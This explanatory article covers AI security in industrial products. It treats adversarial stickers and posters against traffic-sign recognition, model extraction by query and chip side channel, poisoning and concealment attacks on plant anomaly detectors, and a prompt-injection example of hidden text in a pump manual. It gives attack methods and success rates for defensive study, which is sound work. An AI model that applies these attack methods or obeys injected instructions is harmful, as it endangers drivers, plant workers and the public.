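# Securing AI in industrial products, and how large manufacturers assign responsibility for AI risk

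## What AI does in industrial products and who answers for its security

Industrial AI is the use of trained models in machines, in the controllers that run them and in the software used to design them. A trained model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An inspection camera learns from photographs to tell a cracked casting from a sound one. A car's driver-assistance system learns to find lanes and signs, and an engineering assistant built on a language model drafts control code from a typed request. Securing such a product means protecting the model as well as the software and hardware around it. Since the model's output may move a machine, a wrong output can stop a production line or injure someone.

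### Operational technology and its levels

Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, which Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT alongside factory controls. Much of the field takes its vocabulary from the guide.

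The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity, such as the level of liquid in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and computes a command. A valve or motor carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. According to NIST, each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes.

In much of manufacturing, the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs its program and switches its outputs in a fixed cycle. Engineers program it with instructions for logic, timing, counting and arithmetic. On a car assembly line, a PLC may run a process with no central server and almost no human involvement, so a wrong value in the PLC can reach the machine before anyone notices.

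The Purdue Model sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels, from the machinery at level 0 to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. The table below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight partner agencies.

| Purdue level | What sits there | One use of AI |
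|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Sensor readings serve as training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | A small pre-trained model in the controller flags anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory systems for one line or process | A model spots early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
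| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians (databases of past readings) | A model predicts when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | IT systems for company-wide processes | Language models and AI agents help with business workflows |

Predictive models are the main type of AI at levels 0 to 3. Language models appear mainly at levels 4 and 5, often using data exported from the plant's OT network. The boundary is less strict in practice than in the table. For example, an assistant that writes PLC code may run in a vendor's cloud, far above level 1, but its output ends up in a controller at that level.

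The levels describe a hierarchy. To decide which devices may communicate, engineers use two concepts, zones and conduits, from IEC 62443, the main family of international standards for the security of industrial automation systems. A zone is a group of devices with the same security requirements, such as the PLCs and operator screens of one packaging line. A conduit is the set of communication channels between zones, and engineers specify its protection, such as a firewall, encryption or a list of permitted senders. A model built into a device can add an unplanned conduit. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. Such a connection opens a channel from outside the company to the plant floor.

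### Products, factories and attackers

In industry, "AI risk" can refer to risk from AI in a product, AI in the manufacturer's own factory, or AI used by an attacker. The manufacturer's duties and powers differ a good deal across these three cases.

When AI is part of a product, the maker designs the product once and ships it to sites the maker may never see. Suppliers of grid equipment, for instance, have begun to build in models that predict changes in grid frequency. Every unit carries the same model, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on the others, and the maker depends on customers to install any replacement model.

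A manufacturer is the operator in its own factory. CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that wants a model to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they list is that the company replaces equipment too early. The company controls the data, knows the machine and can switch the model off quickly. Large manufacturers are often both operator and seller, since they run their factories partly on equipment they also sell, and a policy for one role doesn't automatically cover the other.

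Attackers can use AI against products that contain none. For example, they may use a language model to search ordinary controller software for flaws. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Adversarial Machine Learning* and suggest that defenders also use AI tools to find vulnerabilities. The familiar remedies are patching, access control and separated networks, and they apply to a PLC with no AI model as well as to a robot that has several.

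### Four attacks on a trained model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025) is NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues divide the field into predictive AI, which classifies and forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They then sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Four of their attack classes matter most for industrial products.

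**Evasion** means altering an input so that a finished model gives a wrong output, often by a change too small for a person to notice. Given a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) is the output the attacker wants. Eykholt and colleagues caused a classifier to misidentify real road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

**Poisoning** happens during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, or changes the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial control, where some plants use models to detect attacks from sensor signals. Operators often retrain these detectors on new readings because a plant's normal behaviour drifts. During retraining, an attacker who controls some sensors can imitate the signals that a later attack will produce. The detector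 then learns to treat those signals as normal and raises no alarm when the attack happens.

Poisoning is hard to carry out because the attacker needs some control over the training. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders could send them. A detector that retrains on live plant data has the same weakness if an attacker can get at the sensors.

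**Model extraction** means building a working copy of a model. The attacker sends the model many inputs and learns from the outputs, or measures the hardware while the model runs. A competitor that buys an inspection camera can do either in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. Batina and colleagues recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware. An exact copy is impossible in theory, and even a functionally equivalent one is computationally very hard to guarantee, but a model that performs about as well may be enough for a thief. The copy also helps with evasion, because the attacker can study its internals to work out which inputs will mislead the original.

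**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, which receive their developer's instructions and the material they are working on through the same channel. An attacker who can write into that material can therefore add instructions. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to summarise a pump manual, and the file contains a line of invisible text telling the model to report a higher pressure limit. The engineer gets a dangerous number despite having done nothing unusual. If the assistant is an AI agent, which can carry out actions through software tools, the hidden line might make it change a setting or send plant data to an outsider.

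Keeping a model's design secret gives only limited protection against evasion. Researchers have misled classifiers that they could only query, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They have also developed attacks on a substitute model that then worked on the real target. A cloud provider can at least count queries and cut off a suspicious customer, but a manufacturer usually can't monitor queries to the model inside a camera it has sold.

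### Why a patch often does not help

When a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message, someone can find the faulty line of code, rewrite it and test that the fault is gone. When a model misreads a sign with stickers on it, there may be no such line to fix. The code runs as intended, and the weakness is in the large set of numbers that training produced, which also give the right answer on a clean sign.

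The developer can add manipulated signs to the training data and retrain the model, which researchers call adversarial training. This helps, but the new model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and somebody may find a new sticker that works. Other defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen published defences.

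Two other approaches have held up better, but both have limits. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee against changes below a certain size, though usually only for some inputs. A sticker that drastically alters a small area may well exceed that size. Formal verification proves properties of the network itself, but the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network.

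The main difficulty with poisoning is detecting it. A backdoored model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears, so it can pass ordinary tests. Once the developer knows about the backdoor, pruning or retraining the network can often remove it, though researchers have also designed backdoors that survive some kinds of retraining. Extraction is even harder to remedy, because updating the product does not change a copy of the model that someone else already has.

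Prompt injection is possible because of how language models process text. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in documents and can filter what it reads, but as of March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues judged that no mitigation gave full protection. They suggest designing systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed, for instance by giving few permissions to a model that reads outside documents. For an engineering assistant, that would mean having a person or a separate program check its draft before it reaches the controller.

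Ordinary patches still matter in an industrial product that contains an AI model. The product also has an operating system, network services and passwords, and an update can repair a coding error in any of them. A security team that receives a report about an "AI vulnerability" therefore first has to establish whether the fault is in the model or in one of these other parts.

### What changes in a plant

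Office IT security prioritizes keeping data confidential and correct. In OT, NIST puts human safety first, then protection of the process, and treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but locking an operator out during an emergency could be more dangerous than allowing more attempts.

Availability matters nearly as much, because many industrial processes run continuously. Operators cannot restart a controller in the middle of a chemical process just to try to fix a problem. NIST describes outages that plants must plan days or weeks ahead, and updates that both the vendor and the user must test thoroughly before installation. The updated system may then need revalidation, a check that it still does its job. Some equipment runs on operating systems that vendors no longer support,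 and some customers lose their vendor's support if they install third-party security software without approval.

NIST puts the usual life of an IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A controller that enters service in 2026 with an AI model inside may still be running in 2040. By then it will face attacks that nobody had thought of when its developers trained the model. Every retrained version has to go through the same slow testing and planned downtime as any other update.

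When a patch has to wait, a plant can place a filtering device in front of the vulnerable machine to block known attacks. This is a reasonable stopgap for software flaws, but it will probably do little against evasion, since the filter examines network traffic and a sticker in front of a camera produces normal traffic. Many sensors and their communication protocols also lack authentication, so an intruder on the network can replay old readings or invent new ones. This exposes a model that takes those readings as input to evasion, and to poisoning if it later trains on them.

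The older practice of separating safety systems from other controls limits the damage a misled AI model can do. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system responding correctly. Plants with hazardous processes often assign it to a separate safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically and logically separate from all other controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate. The separation makes it hard for a misled model elsewhere in the plant to prevent a shutdown. The protection weakens if the manufacturer gives the safety function to a trained model.

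### Who answers for it

The chief security officer is the executive with the highest responsibility for cybersecurity. The title varies and is often chief information security officer (CISO). NIST recommends a charter for operational technology (OT) security in which senior management decides who owns what and gives a mandate to the most senior person responsible, such as the CISO.

Companies usually have dedicated staff for product security, the security of what they sell. A product security officer sets security requirements for the development teams of a product line and judges whether each product meets them before release. A product incident response team, which Siemens calls ProductCERT, receives vulnerability reports from researchers and customers, presses the developers for a fix and tells customers what to do. Companies may place both under the chief security officer or keep them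 in engineering.

A chief AI officer decides how the company builds, buys and uses models. The role is newer than the others and less clearly defined. In many companies, its main purpose is to get AI into use, which can conflict with a security officer's wish to wait for another round of tests. The plant manager is responsible for the output and safety of one site and has a large say in when a production line stops for an update. The board of directors approves the budget and the amount of risk the company will accept, and supervises the executives who manage that risk.

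The chief security officer is seldom in charge of the product, the model or the plant. Suppose a researcher reports that a patterned label on a crate makes a warehouse robot's camera overlook a person standing next to it. The incident response team receives the report, but the head of the robot business decides whether to withdraw the function and lose sales. The training data may be held by the AI group, or by an outside supplier that doesn't want to share it. Once a new model is ready, the managers of customers' warehouses choose when to install it. The chief security officer can write rules in advance, insist on tests, take the matter to the board and, in some companies, block a release, but other people decide whether to retrain the model or halt the robots.

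Critics have complained about this gap in OT for some time, without reference to AI. In *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity to OT*, a trade-press article from Industrial Cyber, the commentator Butrimas objects that the guide names many company officials but puts none in charge. He expects the job to go to a CISO with a computer-science background, and doubts that the guide will then achieve what its writers hope.

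He has a point, because control engineers, not IT staff, typically manage the control networks. NIST therefore asks for a team of control engineers, system operators and IT security professionals. Such a team would catch many mistakes that a CISO would make alone. It still needs someone with the authority to decide when the security staff want to take a model out of service and the business wants to keep the line running.

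## Driver-assistance cameras: misleading a model and copying it

A driver-assistance camera behind the windscreen sends images to a model that finds lanes, vehicles and road signs. Some cars only show the results on the dashboard, while others use them to set the cruising speed or help steer. An attacker can try to mislead the model (evasion) by putting a sticker or poster in the camera's view, without touching the car. An attacker can also buy the car, or just the camera, and study it in a workshop to try to copy the model (model extraction).

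### Evasion as an optimisation problem

To a model, an image is a long list of numbers *x*, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The model *f* turns *x* into an answer, and *y* is the correct answer. Developers train the model with a loss function *L*, which measures how wrong an answer is, and adjust the model until the loss is small. An attacker leaves the model as it is and adjusts the image until the loss is large. Formally, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

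maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the change hard to notice. Researchers often take ‖δ‖ to be the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 means that no pixel changes by more than 3% of the full range. To get a particular wrong answer *y*′, such as a speed limit of 85 when the sign says 35, an attacker instead minimises *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*′). The same formula covers attacks on a plant's anomaly detector, with sensor readings in place of pixels.

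An attacker who has the model can compute its gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims δ back to the bound and repeats. In a 2014 example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a network classified an image as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after they added faint noise. An attacker without the model has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or compute δ on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one.

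On a real road, an attacker cannot add δ to the image inside the camera and can only change an object in the scene. Several things then distort the pattern before it reaches the model. Printers reproduce some colours badly. Distance removes detail. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that covers 50 degrees, a 60 cm sign at 30 m is only about 30 pixels across, so a fine pattern blurs into grey. Viewing the sign at an angle squeezes the pattern, and sun, dusk and headlights change its contrast. The pattern also has to work in many successive frames as the car approaches.

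Attackers therefore apply random changes of size, angle, brightness and blur to the image during the search, and choose the δ that gives the highest average loss across these changes. Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation. It tends to produce bold, coarse patterns. The limit on each pixel no longer serves a purpose, so attackers usually restrict the area instead and change a small patch as strongly as they like.

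In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how light and distance affect an attack. They printed a 60 cm poster that a detection model misidentified as a STOP sign and filmed it from up to 30 m away. The model detected a STOP sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. A second poster, which imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions. Distance affected some models far more than others. The STOP poster always misled an older detector, YOLO v4, within 10 m, but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 m. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, misidentified it as a STOP sign at every distance.

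### The Tesla tests of 2019 and 2020

The best-known early tests on production cars used Teslas. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Model S with software version 2018.6.1. That car had no separate rain sensor. Instead, a neural network scored the likelihood of rain from 0 to 1 using the image from a wide-angle camera, and the wipers started when the score was high enough.

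The researchers intercepted the image on its way to the network and substituted their own. They began with 50 random noise patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best patterns found so far. The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204 and the wipers started, although a person could hardly see any difference in the image. This noise was useless outside the computer, because nobody can alter every pixel of the view through a windscreen. The team then put a television in front of the car and optimised the picture it displayed, scoring each version through the car's own camera. Fine black and white speckles barely changed the score, probably because the camera could not resolve them. A coarser texture, similar to water or cells, switched the wipers on.

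The lane tests had more serious implications. Keen Lab first tried to make the car overlook a lane marking, but this worked only with patches that a driver would notice. It was easier to make the car detect a lane that didn't exist. The researchers stuck a few small markers on the road at an intersection, and the car, steering itself in Autosteer mode, followed them into the oncoming lane.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's summary of the work includes Tesla's replies. Tesla called the test with a television in front of the windscreen unrealistic. It responded to the lane test by saying that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be prepared to do so. The researchers had also broken into the Autopilot computer through ordinary software flaws and steered the car with a gamepad. For those flaws, Tesla pointed to security updates from 2017 and 2018, but it named no such update for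 the stickers used in the lane test.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The test that drew most attention came a few months later in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee. It used two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers put four stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the car read 85. They then reduced the stickers to one strip of black tape, about two inches long, that lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the car still read 85.

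In McAfee's video, the cruise control took the false limit as its target and began to accelerate, and the researcher braked well before the car reached 85. The driver had to switch the function on by double-tapping a lever after the camera misread the sign. The researchers told The Register (2020) that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake, and Fortune (2020) reported McAfee's view that the flaw posed no serious risk to motorists.

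McAfee disclosed its findings to Tesla and Mobileye in autumn 2019, and neither had plans to fix the existing platform. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such signs, and a 2020 car with the latest camera did read them correctly, though McAfee described its testing as very limited. Tesla had bought the older cameras from Mobileye and stopped using them in 2016, so owners of the older cars were left with the weakness. Regulators have since addressed this situation with UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity.

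### Four production cars and their memory for signs

Both Tesla tests covered only one brand and old hardware. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined whether published attacks work on commercial cars in general. The study, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, covers four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. By agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers list five candidate models without revealing which four they used.

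The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from recognising it. They rebuilt three attacks from earlier papers (RP2, SIB and FTE). Because the cars' software is secret, they prepared each attack on two publicly available detection models. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. Five pairs, three attacks and two models make 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons.

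Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, both in all three runs. Both involved the STOP sign and the same car. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other academic models. FTE, which had the highest rate in its own paper, failed on all four cars.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars | Frames in which the sign stays hidden, attacker knows the model | The same attack, estimated for a car that remembers signs |
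|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The last two columns come from a discovery about how the cars store signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. They had stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that point, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

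This memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could read it, because a single correct reading is stored. A fake sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose that an approach contains *m* such moments and that the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*:

- hiding a sign succeeds with probability *p*^*m*
- faking a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

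With *p* = 50% and *m* = 5, hiding succeeds in about 3% of approaches and faking in about 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

In the full version, Wang and colleagues let *p* vary with distance and calculate *m* as *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the camera can first read the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time the car needs to store a reading. The formula suggests that the rooftop test was unusually hard on hiding attacks. If a sign is readable from 30 m and the car needs one second to store it, there are about 13 moments at 5 mph, the test speed, and only about two at 30 mph. A patch that works 80% of the time at each moment would hide the sign in 5% of approaches at 5 mph and in about 61% at 30 mph. The formula treats the moments as independent, which they probably are not, since the same print in the same light is likely to keep working or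 keep failing.

Memory cannot explain all the results either. The one car that does not remember signs resisted every attack on its STOP sign, while the car that two attacks misled does remember them. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor and leave the other causes open, because they could not look inside the systems. They can rule out stored maps, because the test sign had just been put up on a car park roof and was not on any map.

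The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of the five candidate brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. The study is still much better evidence than the single-car tests before it. It casts doubt on whether a published sticker will hide signs from cars in general, but it also shows that stickers designed for a different model could make one popular car miss a STOP sign every time.

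### Fake signs, infrared light and steering

If memory favours fake signs, attackers should succeed more often with them, and newer work supports this. Ma and colleagues, who include two members of the NDSS team, used an image generator to design posters that look like street art or advertising to people but like a traffic sign to a model. They drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters ten times per scenario, moving the car away after each run to clear its memory. The car's display showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs.

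The posters were less successful as camouflage. Of 121 people who looked at images of them, 21% thought they saw a real sign, and only 41% thought they were likely to see such an image in daily life. The road tests measured what the car displayed but not whether it braked, so Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where the car stopped for the fake STOP sign in all ten trials. It recognised the posters from older attacks too late to react.

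Other researchers have tried to make attacks on signs less visible. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines the pattern to the edge of the sign, because drivers look at the symbol in the middle. Other attacks use near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors register. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) includes outdoor tests from a car at 10 and 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses a spinning strip of infrared lamps in front of the sign. The strip looks transparent, and the attacker can switch the pattern on remotely for one chosen car and change it for another model. Someone inspecting the sign later would see nothing wrong with it, but might find the device.

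Some attacks now target the steering directly. Many newer driving systems use one network to plan a path from the camera image, with no separate step that reads signs. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers displayed patches on a phone in front of a physical test platform. One patch turned the steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, another by 13.1 degrees to the right, and a third brought it back to almost straight. An attacker who can switch between patches could try to guide a vehicle instead of just crashing it.

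*Off the Rails* (2026) tested four such planning models on recorded drives. On one representative recording, a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a random texture left the collision rates unchanged. Across all recordings, the most resistant model's driving score fell by no more than 3.3%. The researchers attribute this small drop to the difficulty of making one patch that works everywhere, since purely digital changes to the image degraded the same model badly.

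Misleading a car's camera does not necessarily cause an accident. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches kept their effect after printing and photographing, but the test covered only the detector. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks hid objects from the detector more than 70% of the time but did not affect the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included. A manufacturer that wants to know its risk has to test the whole car, which few academic groups can afford to do.

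### Copying a model by asking it questions

Most of these attacks start from a substitute model, and a better substitute makes them more likely to transfer. An attacker can obtain one by extraction. Bosch, one of the largest car-parts suppliers, sells a product called AIShield that tests customers' models for this weakness and offers protection against it. The attack has four steps:

1. Send the target model *f* a large number of inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on.
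2. Record the outputs *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), and so on.
3. Train a new model *g* until its outputs match the recorded ones as closely as possible.
4. Compute the gradient of *g*, prepare misleading inputs offline and try only the best of them on *f*.

The attacker does not need correctly labeled data, because the target model's outputs serve as labels. Bosch has claimed that this method copied a model in under two hours with less than 4% loss of accuracy.

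AIShield's sample reports show less faithful copies. The *Vulnerability Analysis* of 4 March 2024 covers a segmentation model, which marks the region of an image that an object occupies. The score is the area where the marked region and the true one overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. After 500 queries, the copy scored 58, against 77 for the original. AIShield rated the risk as low. The report gives the copy's "relative" score as 58% in one place and 28% in another, so it warrants caution.

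A report of 21 February 2024 from AIShield covers an attack on a forecasting model rather than a camera. The attack copied the model using 50,000 queries and no knowledge of its internals, and AIShield rated the risk as critical. The copy's typical error was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the original, but that could still be small enough for the copy to be useful, depending on the scale of the data. The copy took about 1 millisecond per forecast, compared with 569 for the original.

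AIShield covered the fourth step in a report of 20 March 2024, after testing evasion attacks on an extracted copy of an image classifier. The share of successful attacks rose with the permitted change ε, from 2% at 0.05 to 17% at 0.2, 44% at 0.3 and 72% at 0.5. The report doesn't state the scale of ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 allows every pixel to change by half the full range, which anyone would notice. At the small values that could go unnoticed, the classifier resisted most attacks. AIShield labels these rates as results on the copy, and some images that mislead a copy won't mislead the original.

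Bosch has an interest in alarming results because it sells the defence. Even the report that rates the risk as low and lists "No" under "Defense Recommended" goes on to suggest Bosch's real-time protection. The figures also date from early 2024 and are now outdated. They illustrate how the method works, but not how well a current camera would resist it.

### Copying a model by measuring its chip

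A manufacturer can hide a model's outputs, but the chip still gives off electromagnetic signals while it works. North Carolina State University's press release *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs models inside devices instead of in a data centre. Kurian, Aysu and two colleagues at the university published the underlying paper in December 2024.

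The researchers placed a probe on the chip and recorded the electromagnetic field while a model was running. A neural network runs its layers in sequence, and each kind of layer leaves a characteristic trace. The team compared the first layer's trace with 5,000 known traces from an identical chip and took the best match. They used that match to choose the 5,000 candidates for the next layer, and repeated this through the last layer. Working layer by layer avoids comparing whole networks, which have far too many variants.

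They report recovering the design of the network, such as the type and size of each layer, with 99.91% accuracy. The attack does not recover the trained numbers inside the network. A thief would still have to train those, for example on recorded outputs, but would start with the right architecture. The attack also requires access to the chip while it runs and a second chip of the same type. That would be a serious obstacle in a guarded data centre, but someone who has bought the product already has that access and can easily get a second chip. The researchers informed Google.

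### What each defence costs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing time because, for every batch of images, the developers first search for the worst δ within the bound and then adjust the model to give the right answer anyway. It also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A model trained this way against faint noise has not been trained to handle infrared light.

Making a model robust to one kind of error can make it more prone to another. Keen Lab suspected that Tesla had trained its lane model on many broken and half-covered markings, which would explain why the researchers could hardly make a lane disappear. The same training may make the model more likely to detect a lane where there are only a few stickers. AIShield recommends hardening in its sample reports but includes no measurements of a model before and after, so a customer cannot tell from the reports what hardening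 achieves.

A second sensor helps when it measures something that the attacker's trick leaves unchanged. The traditional rain sensor detects how drops change the reflection of light in the windscreen, and as Keen Lab pointed out, it does not share the neural network's flaw. However, it adds a part to every car. Sign readings are harder to check with a second sensor, because radar cannot read a printed number. A digital map can supply the usual speed limit, but maps go out of date and lack temporary signs at roadworks, where a correct limit matters most. Wang and colleagues found that, for 12 of 13 brands with sign recognition, websites and manuals mention only a camera as the source.

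Software can easily apply some of the same logic. A car could reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway or ask the driver to confirm a jump from 35 to 85, though it would occasionally reject a real sign. Remembering signs already gives some protection against attacks that hide them, since the camera needs only one good reading. A defence against fake signs has to work throughout the approach, and the car will also remember any false reading it accepts. The last safeguard in both Tesla cases was the driver, who becomes less dependable as the car takes over more of the driving.

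Limits on queries are of little use in a car, where every camera frame is a query. At 20 frames a second, a camera processes 50,000 images in about 42 minutes of normal operation, so a limit strict enough to stop an attacker would also stop the camera. In practice, the attacker is slowed mainly by the time it takes to extract the model's answers. Keen Lab needed at least one second for each attempt on the Tesla, and at that speed 50,000 queries take almost 14 hours. A manufacturer can lengthen this by showing only the final sign and not the model's confidence scores, but its own service engineers then have less information when a customer reports a fault.

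Encrypting the stored model prevents a thief from simply copying the file. It is worth doing, but not every manufacturer has done it. Keen Lab, for example, found the Autopilot software in an unencrypted image. Encryption requires the manufacturer to manage secret keys in every unit for the life of the car. It does not prevent attacks that query the model, and it cannot stop the attack on the Edge TPU, because the chip must decrypt the model to run it. Protecting against that attack requires disguising the chip's signals. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding such protection to Edge TPUs already on the market. Disguising signals generally takes extra computation, and a camera has only a fraction of a second to process each frame.

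Bosch's real-time protection detects suspicious queries. In a car, such a monitor has to judge each frame as it arrives and has no customer account to block. Attackers can also optimise their inputs to fool both the detector and the model. False alarms are another problem, since a camera sees thousands of dirty, faded and half-hidden signs in a year. The manufacturer must also decide what the car does after an alarm. If the car ignores every suspicious sign, an attacker can hide a real STOP sign by making it look suspicious. Warning the driver and handing over the decision is safer, provided that the driver is paying attention.

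## Anomaly detectors in water and process plants

A waterworks has sensors for levels, flows, pressures and valve positions, often more than its operators can watch. Some plants therefore use an anomaly detector, a model that learns how the readings normally vary together and raises an alarm when they don't fit that pattern. Because the detector does not control any machinery, the main danger is that it misses an attack, and someone overfills a tank or wears out a valve while the operators see nothing unusual. Attackers can try to evade the detector, as they do with a car's camera. They can also try to poison it by tampering with the plant's recent data, which is often used to retrain it.

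### From readings to an alarm

Engineers usually train a detector on normal operation alone, since recordings of attacks are scarce and staging them could damage the plant. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the current readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It does this well for familiar combinations of readings and badly for unfamiliar ones. Other designs predict the next readings from earlier ones. Either way, the detector compares each reading *x* with the model's value *x̂* and averages the squared differences over all *n* sensors:

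error = (1/*n*) × [(*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x̂*ₙ)²]

A reconstruction-based anomaly detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold θ. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies a detector whose developers set θ so that 99.5% of the errors on the training data stayed below it.

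In one example, a tank has three sensors, each scaled from 0 to 1, and θ is 0.001. An attacker reports a low water level so that the controller keeps filling the tank.

| Sensor | Normal reading | Model's value | Reading under attack | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Outflow | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| **Error** | 0.0001 | | 0.0195 | |

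The forged level pushes the error to almost 20 times the threshold. But in a plant with 82 sensors, the same false reading would add only 0.0007 to the average and might go unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) uses a detector based on the largest single error instead of the average. To ignore brief spikes, it raises an alarm only if that error stays above θ for a whole window of readings, so it also misses any attack shorter than the window.

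### Forged readings have to agree

An attacker can alter a few pixels and still have a plausible photograph, but sensor readings allow less freedom because they describe one physical process. If more water enters a tank than leaves it, the level must rise at a rate that depends on the tank's area. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, call agreement between sensors spatial consistency and agreement over time temporal consistency. To be plausible, a forgery needs both, including when it begins and ends.

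The attacker may also control the sensors of only one pumping station, while the others keep reporting true values. Trial and error is risky, since every failed attempt may set off the alarm. And the attacker has to compute each false value before the next reading is due.

Erba and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They used 43 sensor and status signals from BATADAL, a simulated water network, and 82 from WADI, a physical testbed in Singapore. They tried three attacks: replaying old normal readings, searching for harmless-looking values with full knowledge of the detector, and passing the readings through the attacker's own autoencoder, which was trained on intercepted data and needed no knowledge of the detector. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of readings during an attack that it flagged.

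| Concealment | BATADAL, all signals forged | WADI, all signals forged | BATADAL, one controller's signals | WADI, one controller's signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | 0% | 7% | 36% | 64% |
| Search with full knowledge | 14% | 7% | 34% | 12% |
| Attacker's autoencoder | 14% | 31% | 34% | 36% |

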